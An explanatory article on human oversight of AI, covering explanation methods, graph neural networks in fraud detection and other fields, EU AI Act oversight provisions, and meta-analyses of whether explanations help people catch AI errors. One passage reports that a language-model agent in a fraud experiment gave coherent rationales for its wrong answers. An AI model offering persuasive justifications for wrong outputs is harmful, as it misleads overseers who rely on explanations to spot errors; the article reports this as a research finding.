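# Do Explanations Help People Oversee AI, and Why Are Graph Neural Networks Harder to Explain?

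## What are human oversight, explanation methods and graph neural networks?

People oversee an AI system when they deliberately monitor it, and can intervene, to reduce the harm it may cause. Explanation methods produce explanations of why an AI model gave an output. Developers often give these explanations to overseers, assuming that someone who knows why a system reached its answer will more easily notice when the answer is wrong. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that learns from networks of connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the accounts in a payment system. An explanation of a GNN has to cover the connections as well as the items.

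### Overseers and users

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, proposed a longer version of the definition of oversight given above. The word "deliberate" in the definition means that an organisation has to assign someone to the job, train them and give them the power to act. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is little evidence that it works. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems.

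At a bank, for example, an analyst may review payments that an AI system has flagged as suspicious. Banks typically refer suspicious activity to an internal investigation team and may then report confirmed cases to the authorities, according to *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England on detecting money laundering. Someone has to check the flags because many can be wrong. In the project's simulated payment system, about 1% of accounts were illicit, and each detection model flagged the riskiest 1%. The models that stood in for the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts, so more than half of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

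The analyst can have the role of user, overseer, or both, depending on what she does with the flags. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where people and an AI system do a job, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that job and step in. An analyst who treats the day's flags as a work list is a user of the system. She acts as an overseer when she looks for flags that make no sense and frauds the system missed, overrides the system, and reports recurring faults to the people who can retrain it.

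Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by their causal effect on a process. If no payment goes out until the analyst signs it off, she is a gate, because the process cannot finish without her. If the system releases and blocks payments by itself and she can stop or reverse it, she is a switch. Oversight in their sense is a switch role, and the overseer must also be prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce the risk substantially by intervening. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is a gate, not an overseer. The same person may fill both roles, but Baum and Laux expect this to cause problems, since taking part in a process can make a person lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They propose having someone independent review patterns across many cases. The roles also mix outside banking. *AI Agents Push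 Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy and ask their users to approve actions along the way.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the system has flagged a payment to an account opened two days ago. An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, so the age of the account might get a high score and the time of day a low one. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the system would have let the payment through if the account had been a year old. An explanation by example shows similar past cases alongside the present one. A rule states a condition that leads to the output, such as "the account is less than a week old and the amount is above 5,000". A system can combine these forms. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026)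 built an experimental fraud-detection pipeline that supplied both attributions and comparisons with labelled past cases. The attributions came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a model's output among its input features using a formula from cooperative game theory.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure run on a trained model that was not built to explain itself. Liu, Feng and Hu, in *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, list flexibility as one advantage of this approach, because it places few restrictions on the type of model. The alternative is to build a model that explains itself, such as a decision tree, whose branches a person can follow. Liu and colleagues consider it extremely hard to build a transparent deep neural network that matches the best performance. As a compromise, some developers train a simple model, such as a tree or a set of rules, to imitate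 the outputs of a complex one. People can read the simple model, but it is not guaranteed to reach its answers in the same way.

Explanations also differ in scope. Some explain a single output, such as why the model flagged a particular payment, while others explain what the whole model generally treats as a sign of fraud. Which kind an overseer needs depends on their role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three types of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers monitor behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. An analyst reviewing one payment needs an explanation of that payment, but the same explanation is of little use to a developer deciding whether to retrain the model unless the same odd reason keeps appearing in other cases.

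### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The two often coincide, so they are easy to confuse, but Sharma's experiment includes conditions under which they could differ.

Sharma used PaySim, a simulated record of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. An early version of the fraud model reached a suspiciously high average precision of 0.998, where 1 means finding every fraud without raising false alarms. The change in the sender's recorded balance matched the payment amount to within one currency unit in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, but in only 21.3% of legitimate ones. Sharma attributes this to how the simulator generates its data, and removed the sender's balance fields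 before continuing.

If the fields had stayed in, a faithful attribution would have put the sender's balance at the top of the list. An analyst would have found this absurd, since correct bookkeeping is no sign of fraud. An attribution that pointed to a large sum and an unfamiliar recipient would have looked sensible but misdescribed the model. The faithful attribution is more useful to an overseer because it gives her the best chance of finding out that the near-perfect score depends on a quirk of the data and will not hold up on real payments.

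A wrong answer can also come with a plausible explanation. Sharma had an agent built on a large language model investigate uncertain cases and write down its reasons. On a balanced sample, the agent was right in 65.0% of cases, while a simple cut-off on the fraud model's score was right in 71.7%. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent rationale for each of these errors.

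### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). In a payment graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges are payments; in a molecule, they are atoms and bonds. The connections can hold information that no single item has. One payment may look ordinary while the pattern of transfers around it points to a coordinated group. In a controlled test with a fraud ring spread over several accounts, Sharma found that a model with features drawn from the graph recovered every transaction in the ring, while a model without them missed roughly a quarter. The same kind of feature brought no improvement on the full PaySim test set, so the benefit depends on the kind of fraud. The BIS Innovation Hub found that analysis of the whole payment network helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, with the largest gains on complex schemes that ran across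 many accounts and banks. Neither project used a GNN for these results, but they show why someone might want one.

An ordinary neural network takes a list of numbers of fixed length. A graph can have any number of nodes, and its nodes come in no natural order. GNNs get round this by message passing, a repeated step in which the network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, with the same formula at every node. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, gives the general form in three parts, which combine into one line:

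$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ stands for the numbers at node $v$ after $l$ rounds, $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ for any numbers that describe the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the size of a payment. MSG computes a message from each neighbour. AGGREGATE combines the messages and must give the same result whatever their order, so designers mostly choose a sum, a mean or a maximum. UPDATE merges the combined message with the node's own numbers.

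In a small example, accounts A, B and C have all exchanged payments with one another, and D has exchanged payments only with C. Each account starts with the number of past fraud reports against it, which is 1 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and 4 for D. Each message is the neighbour's number, unchanged. The aggregation step sums the messages, and the update step adds that sum to the node's own number.

| Account | Neighbours | Start | After round one | After round two |
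| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, C | 1 | 1 + (2 + 0) = 3 | 3 + (3 + 7) = 13 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 2 + (1 + 0) = 3 | 3 + (3 + 7) = 13 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 | 0 + (1 + 2 + 4) = 7 | 7 + (3 + 3 + 4) = 17 |
| D | C | 4 | 4 + (0) = 4 | 4 + (7) = 11 |

C starts with the fewest reports but has the highest number after one round, entirely because of its neighbours. A has never dealt with D, so D's reports don't affect A in round one, but they reach A through C in round two. If D had started at 0, A would have ended on 9 instead of 13. After $L$ rounds, a node's numbers can depend on everything within $L$ steps of it. The nodes and edges that can affect a prediction in this way make up its receptive field. Information spreads in the same way in a real GNN, which keeps a long list of numbers for each node (an embedding) and, in each round, multiplies the lists by weights learned in training and applies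 a nonlinear function.

The network can then make predictions at three levels. For a node, a final learned function takes that node's numbers and returns a label or a score. With a cut-off of 5 after round one, the example network would flag only account C. For an edge, the network combines the numbers at the two ends. It often multiplies them, which gives 7 × 4 = 28 for C and D and 3 × 3 = 9 for A and B, and converts the product into a probability. For a whole graph, the network pools the numbers of all the nodes, here 3 + 3 + 7 + 4 = 17, and predicts from the pooled value. A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule is toxic needs a whole-graph prediction.

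Well-known types of GNN differ in how they aggregate. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the neighbours' numbers, as in the example, adds the node's own number with an adjustable weight, and passes the total through a small neural network. The graph convolutional network (GCN) gives each neighbour a fixed weight, which is smaller the more connections either node has. Leaving out the learned weights, C would get about 2.3 after round one instead of 7. The graph attention network (GAT) learns to compute each neighbour's weight from the numbers at both nodes. With weights of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for D, for example, C would get 3.5.

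An explanation of a GNN's output usually marks the nodes, edges or node features that mattered most. The marked part of the graph is called the explanation subgraph. In the example, C's score of 7 is easy to explain because 4 came from D, 2 from B and 1 from A. Its score of 17 after round two is harder to explain because A's single report has by then reached C along three routes, one of them through B.

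### Where graph neural networks are in use

In drug discovery, GNNs estimate the properties of molecules. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) explains that determining these properties in the laboratory is slow and expensive, and that a quick estimate can guide which compounds to design. Because the estimate takes the place of a laboratory test, a chemist should stay in charge. If a bad estimate sends a useless compound to the laboratory, the chemist will find the error there, but if it rules out a good compound, the error may never be found.

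The running case comes from fraud detection. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) cites a GNN that researchers applied to eBay transactions, and notes that people typically have to investigate what such models flag, at considerable cost. An error either lets a theft through or blocks a legitimate customer. According to *GraphFAS* (2026), GNN embeddings often lack a clear meaning that risk staff can easily validate. The system it describes, in use at the payment platform Alipay, selects readable features of the transaction network, which people can check and audit.

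Recommendation systems use GNNs on a far larger scale. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *RankGraph-2* that their system at Meta has powered more than 20 launches of features that select items for users. A single poor recommendation does little harm, and no one could review every one, so oversight of such a system is mostly systemic. The faults that matter appear across many recommendations. For instance, popular items accumulate connections that reflect their popularity more than users' interest, and Wu and colleagues had to correct for this when they built the graph.

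The use of GNNs in power grids is at an earlier stage. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed nearly 800 papers on graph-based learning for power systems and found real applications, for example in forecasting and monitoring, but limited deployment overall. GNNs are attractive because they are fast. One GNN in the survey judged whether a grid meets a standard reliability criterion up to 1,000 times faster than conventional optimisation. But a grid failure can have severe consequences for a whole society, and for control tasks GNNs lack the formal guarantees that classical solvers provide. Sadric and colleagues call explanation essential in this setting, yet no more than about 3% of the GNN papers on power systems addressed it in any year.

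In each of these fields, someone must decide whether to rely on an output they cannot easily check, and an explanation is a natural thing to offer them. One question is whether the analyst catches more of the system's errors with an explanation than without one. The other is how the connections in a graph make the model harder to explain. The answers depend on each other. If the explanation of a GNN is unfaithful, even a careful analyst may follow it to the wrong accounts. If it is faithful but lists forty linked accounts without indicating what they have in common, she may get nothing from it in the few minutes she has for the case.

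## What would an explanation have to do for an overseer?

An explanation is worth an overseer's time if it makes her better at preventing harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective at this if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

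Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A bank analyst lacks it if nobody acts on her objections, even when her screen has a button marked "block". Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means she can decide on that action and carry it out, which may be impossible if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the customers whose payments she holds up.

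Explanations mainly support epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues listed sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and marked which conditions each one affects. They linked explanation methods only to epistemic access, whereas training can support all four conditions. Even a very good explanation of a suspicious payment will not help an analyst who has no authority to block the payment, or whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly. Explanations may also have a small indirect effect on intentions. Overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they could not justify changing it. An explanation showing that the output rests on a bad reason would give them a justification to put in the report.

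Even for epistemic access, the analyst needs to know more than why the system produced an output. She also needs to know which kinds of payment it tends to get wrong, what she can do about an error, and what effect that will have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. The experts often went through the answers one by one, at about 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Afterwards they asked for insight into how the system decides and what it is good and bad at. An explanation of a single grade provides little insight into the system's general strengths and weaknesses. In these workshops, the researchers recorded only what overseers want, and people who get the explanations they asked for may still miss the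 same errors.

"Effective" means different things in different fields, and Sterz and colleagues, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, tried to combine these meanings. Philosophers focus largely on whether the overseer is morally responsible for what happens. She is responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if she also has fitting intentions. Psychologists study what people actually notice and do. One of their main worries is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for information oneself, which is especially likely when a system is usually right.

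In engineering, the effectiveness of oversight depends partly on the system's design, which need not involve explanations. Some classifiers, for example, return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people decide more accurately on certain tasks when they have to choose from such a set. In law, oversight is effective if the measures behind it are at least good enough to do their job of reducing risk.

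None of these views specifies how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues left that open on purpose because the answer varies with the setting. An organisation has to look at what overseers do with an explanation to find out whether it gives them enough knowledge.

### What monitoring takes

Gaube and colleagues offer more to measure, because they judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. She needs to know in time that the limit is near, and a reliable warning may help her more than an explanation. In error detection, she has to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires her to do this and leave good outputs alone well enough that she and the system together do better than either would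 alone.

Their definition also allows several people to share oversight across the real-time, systemic and compliance layers described earlier. Someone in one layer can pass a problem to another, so an explanation that is useless to the analyst may still matter to the developer she forwards it to. Some interventions need no explanation. In one of the framework's hospital examples, a compliance officer orders the retraining of a model based on patients' reports. But when Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, they found that dividing oversight between two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility.

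In every layer, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available, the overseer detects it, and she interprets it correctly. An explanation can fail at each of these points. In the simulated payment data from Sharma's experiment, for example, the sender's balance revealed which payments were fraudulent. If the attribution is unfaithful and leaves out the balance, the information isn't available to the analyst. If the balance is one of forty features in small print, she may not detect it. If she sees it but concludes that fraudsters keep unusually tidy accounts, she has misinterpreted a fault in the data as a fact about how fraudsters behave.

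Gaube and colleagues list explainability among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight, but they consider its effectiveness limited. They judge that neither explanations nor transparency guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. An explanation can give an overseer information, but whether she notices and interprets it depends on her attention, training and time. People are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, and some employers reward them for accepting outputs quickly. Relying on AI may also weaken the expertise they would need to judge an explanation, since they get less practice at the task itself.

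### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. Each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. She overrides an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her results therefore depend on her threshold and on her sensitivity, which is how far apart right and wrong outputs appear to her. The usual measure of sensitivity is

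$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and $F$ is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If she overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, $d'$ is 0. The formula assumes that her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width.

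Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. The table compares an analyst without explanations to the same analyst using two invented kinds of explanation, A and B.

| | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | Share of overrides that were justified | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60 | 90 | 40% | 1.53 |
| Explanation A | 75 | 180 | 29% | 1.52 |
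| Explanation B | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.12 |

Explanation A reduces the analyst's overreliance but hardly changes her sensitivity, so counting only the errors she catches would make it look more useful than it is. She accepts 25 wrong outputs instead of 40, but she also overrides twice as many correct ones. Without any explanation, she could have caught about 76 errors by lowering her threshold until she was overriding 20% of correct outputs. A note on her screen saying that the system is often wrong might have had the same effect. Explanation B does improve her sensitivity. With it, she catches 20 more errors than she did without an explanation, and overrides no more correct outputs.

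Suppose each output is a decision to block or release a payment, so each needless override creates a new error. Without an overseer, 100 decisions are wrong. With an overseer who has no explanations, 130 are wrong, because she misses 40 errors and creates 90. The total is 205 with explanation A and 110 with explanation B. If only the number of errors counts, the bank would do better without her in all three cases.

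The overseer may still be worth having, because the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Without explanations, she does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless override. Switching to explanation A helps only if a missed error is more than six times as harmful, because she catches 15 more errors but makes 90 more needless overrides. If missed errors are that harmful, a lower threshold for overriding is the right choice, but a manager can simply tell her to use one.

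The balance also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the analyst without explanations would have the same sensitivity as before but would catch 6 errors and override 99 correct outputs.

For error detection, an explanation must help people tell wrong outputs from right ones, so it has to look different in the two cases. An explanation that is equally convincing or equally worrying beside every output can make people more trusting or more suspicious, but it doesn't help them choose which outputs to override. The language-model agent in Sharma's experiment illustrates this risk, because it gave coherent rationales for wrong answers.

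In systemic oversight, a developer has to tell a sound model from an unsound one, and an explanation can help with that even if it looks the same for right and wrong outputs. An attribution that ranked the sender's balance as the most important input for every payment would have been little help in judging any single payment, but it would have exposed the flaw in Sharma's early model.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

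The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires organisations that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output, but it does not require an explanation of each output. For automation bias, it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it.

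Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, because a warning about it gives the overseer no information about which outputs are wrong. The warning could easily lower her threshold without changing her sensitivity. Sterz and colleagues also criticize the article for singling out one bias when people are subject to many, and for mentioning the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to understand just as well. The requirement of "understanding" is also much less concrete than that of a stop button. Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail, but in a dispute, courts will still have to decide whether the oversight of a particular system was effective.

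The version of the EU AI Act's *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This ties transparency to use, which is close to the standard that signal detection suggests, but the article does not specify how well people must perform.

Article 86 gives a right to explanation to people affected by a decision, not to overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might qualify. The deployer must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the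 AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's inner workings, so an explanation that satisfies the applicant could be of no use to someone looking for the model's errors.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. Most systems already in use by the new dates will be exempt unless their design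 changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 has not been postponed. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act, so the right already formally exists. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim before December 2027.

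The same regulation weakened a duty that affects whether people can use explanations. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now support the development of that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will offer stronger protection for overseers of high-risk systems by requiring that they have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it has also been postponed.

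### The illusion of control

In a 2022 article, Ben Green objected to policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Sterz and colleagues report that he examined 41 policy documents and pointed to a lack of evidence that people can reliably combine their judgement with a system's to reach better decisions than either would alone. If they cannot, requiring oversight may mainly make a flawed system look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues cite him for the worry that the mere presence of overseers creates an illusion of control. They add that blame for failures can then shift from the designers or the organisation to the individual overseer.

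Explanations could make this worse. An analyst who approved a bad payment after seeing the system's reasons looks more culpable than one who saw only a score, even if the reasons gave her no way to spot the error. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who knows too little about her situation is not morally responsible for the outcome. A useless explanation does not give the analyst the knowledge she needed, so she has some moral defence, but they caution against reading their account as a statement of legal liability.

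They also argue against the conclusion that oversight is futile, citing cases in which people caught the errors of automated systems. They describe Green as proposing that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so. A bank could gather some of this evidence by mixing payments with known outcomes into the analyst's queue and counting both the errors she catches and the correct outputs she overrides, with and without explanations. Gaube and colleagues warn that standard tests may not measure everything oversight involves. But if her sensitivity were no higher with the explanations, the bank would have little reason to count them as a safeguard against wrong outputs.

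## Do explanations improve people's decisions on average?

People usually make better decisions with an AI system's help, but on average explanations add little to that benefit. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants sort cases into categories, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, and researchers count the correct answers. Explanations help in some experiments but not in others, so researchers have combined the results in meta-analyses, which estimate an average effect across many studies.

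### How to read an effect size

Experiments use different tasks and score performance differently, so a meta-analysis puts their results on one scale by converting each into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose analysts with explanations classify 76% of payments correctly on average, and analysts without them classify 75% correctly. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 0.1.

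In small samples, this calculation tends to exaggerate the effect. Hedges' $g$ corrects for that:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $s$ is the standard deviation across both groups. The correction lowers the result by about 4% with 10 people in each group, and by less than half a percent with 100 in each.

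By convention, researchers call a $g$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels don't depend on what is at stake, so a "small" effect may be worth having if it prevents serious harm. The same gain in accuracy also produces a larger $g$ when participants' scores vary less.

### What explanations add to AI predictions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study gave separate groups of people the same classification task with different kinds of support. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no support, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). The predictions alone might account for that, so Haag also compared people who saw both with people who saw only the predictions. Those who saw both did better by 0.09 standard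 deviations (0.01 to 0.16).

If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct answers in every hundred, and an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more. If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.09 also means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. For example, some studies did not describe how they assigned people to groups, and others excluded participants after assigning them. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 (-0.01 to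 0.15), which is no longer clearly different from zero.

The figure of 0.28 is uncertain because only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. Weaker studies also did not report larger benefits when the comparison was with no support. Still, a large average benefit from explanations looks unlikely, and the average benefit could be zero.

The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that AI support with explanations improved performance, but it found no effect of explanations compared with AI predictions alone. It covered only nine articles. Haag covered three times as many and found a similarly small effect that was just distinguishable from zero.

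Explanations seem to make a consistently small difference in most of the settings researchers have studied, with a few exceptions. Chance in sampling participants would explain only about half of the variation among Haag's 68 estimates of the added benefit. But when Haag removed the five most unusual estimates, the unexplained share fell to 15%, and the average hardly moved, at 0.10.

The type of explanation does not account for much either. Haag estimated the added benefit separately for three types:

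| Type of explanation | Added benefit over AI predictions only | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | -0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | -0.02 | -0.26 to 0.21 |

In this table, only the interval for attributions excludes zero, but the three intervals overlap heavily, and a direct test found no significant difference between the types. There is too little evidence on examples and counterfactuals to tell whether they are better or worse than attributions.

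Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than what type of explanation it is. A counterfactual might help someone exploring how a system behaves but distract someone who has to sort cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not test this idea.

In some of these experiments, the comparison group also saw how confident the system was in each prediction. If confidence scores help people, Haag's estimate understates what explanations add to a bare prediction. But this comparison may be more useful to a bank, which can often display a confidence score easily and needs to know whether an explanation is worth adding to it.

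### People and AI against the better of the two

People who do better with AI support than without it may still do worse than the AI system alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

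Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Whether people received explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might turn from explanations to other factors, such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

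These figures are not directly comparable with Haag's because the two meta-analyses make different comparisons. The phrase "AI alone" is especially confusing. In discussions of Haag's results, it usually means people who see AI predictions without explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues use it to mean the system's answers with no person involved.

| Meta-analysis | Who or what did the task | Comparison | Average effect |
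| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haag | People with AI predictions and explanations | People with no support | 0.52 |
| Haag | People with AI predictions and explanations | People with AI predictions only | 0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, with or without explanations | People alone | 0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI, with or without explanations | The better of people alone and AI alone | -0.23 |

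All four results can be true at once. For example, analysts might classify 70% of payments correctly by themselves, 78% with AI predictions, and 79% with predictions and explanations, while the system alone gets 82% right. Explanations would then add one percentage point, and predictions and explanations together would add nine, but the analysts would still be three points less accurate than the system. The averages of 0.52 and 0.64 come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them doesn't mean that explanations do harm.

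Haag's comparison better isolates the effect of explanations because it compares groups within the same study. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results with and without explanations across the whole collection of studies, where the tasks, participants and AI systems also differed. Neither comparison showed more than a slight benefit.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks. In classifying bird images, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together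 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who can overrule an AI system are most likely to make its decisions less accurate when it outperforms them, and those are the cases in which organisations tend to adopt AI. The average results give little sign that explanations help in these cases, even though an explanation might be expected to show people when the system has gone wrong.

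### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this picture is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learn the correct answer after making a decision. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback.

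Feedback would probably make explanations more useful. Suppose an analyst sees that the system flagged a payment mainly because the account was new. She can't tell from this alone whether the flag is right. If she later finds out which flags were correct, she may notice that those based on account age are often wrong and start to check them more carefully. Without feedback, she could look at the same explanations for months and never learn this.

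The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was negative, at -0.31 (95% credible interval -0.48 to -0.11). When they had both, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval ran from -0.18 to 0.48, so the combination may not have produced any synergy. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is a correlation between studies, and it rests on 24 effect sizes for explanations with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations without it. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, those 24 come from only four papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and answering law-school admission questions. If people and AI happened to complement each other unusually well in those four papers, the same pattern would appear even if feedback had no effect.

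Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined to their own analysis, one at a time. The direction of the result held each time, but differences that nobody recorded could still account for it. No experiment in the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to compare them, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. In three studies with data on each successive decision, they found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

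If feedback is what makes explanations useful, many overseers will have trouble getting it. A bank may not find out that it released a fraudulent payment until a customer complains weeks later, and it may never find out that a payment it blocked was legitimate. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Mixing test cases with known outcomes into the analyst's queue could give her some prompt, accurate feedback.

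### Could participants have found the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. That participant would need to know the options, the possible outcomes, how the researchers will score the decision, and enough about how likely each outcome is.

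Suppose a participant must judge whether a flagged payment is fraudulent, knowing only that the system classifies 80% of fraudulent payments and 80% of legitimate ones correctly. The flagged payment has an 80% chance of being fraudulent if half of all payments in the experiment are, but only about a 4% chance if one in a hundred is. If both kinds of error are equally bad for her, she should accept every flag in the first case and reject every flag in the second. If the researchers don't tell her how common fraud is, her errors may come from guessing this wrong rather than from failing to use the explanation.

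Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The 39 whose tasks had a correct answer all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of them gave participants enough information to justify such conclusions in every condition, and another three in some conditions. At least 14 of the 39 studies paid participants a flat rate, which gave them no financial reason to study the explanations carefully.

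Their argument also affects how to interpret overreliance. If a system is right 90% of the time and nothing about a particular case suggests an error, accepting its output is reasonable even if it is wrong. A bank can count accepted errors to see how much harm is getting past its analyst, but the count does not show that she used her information badly.

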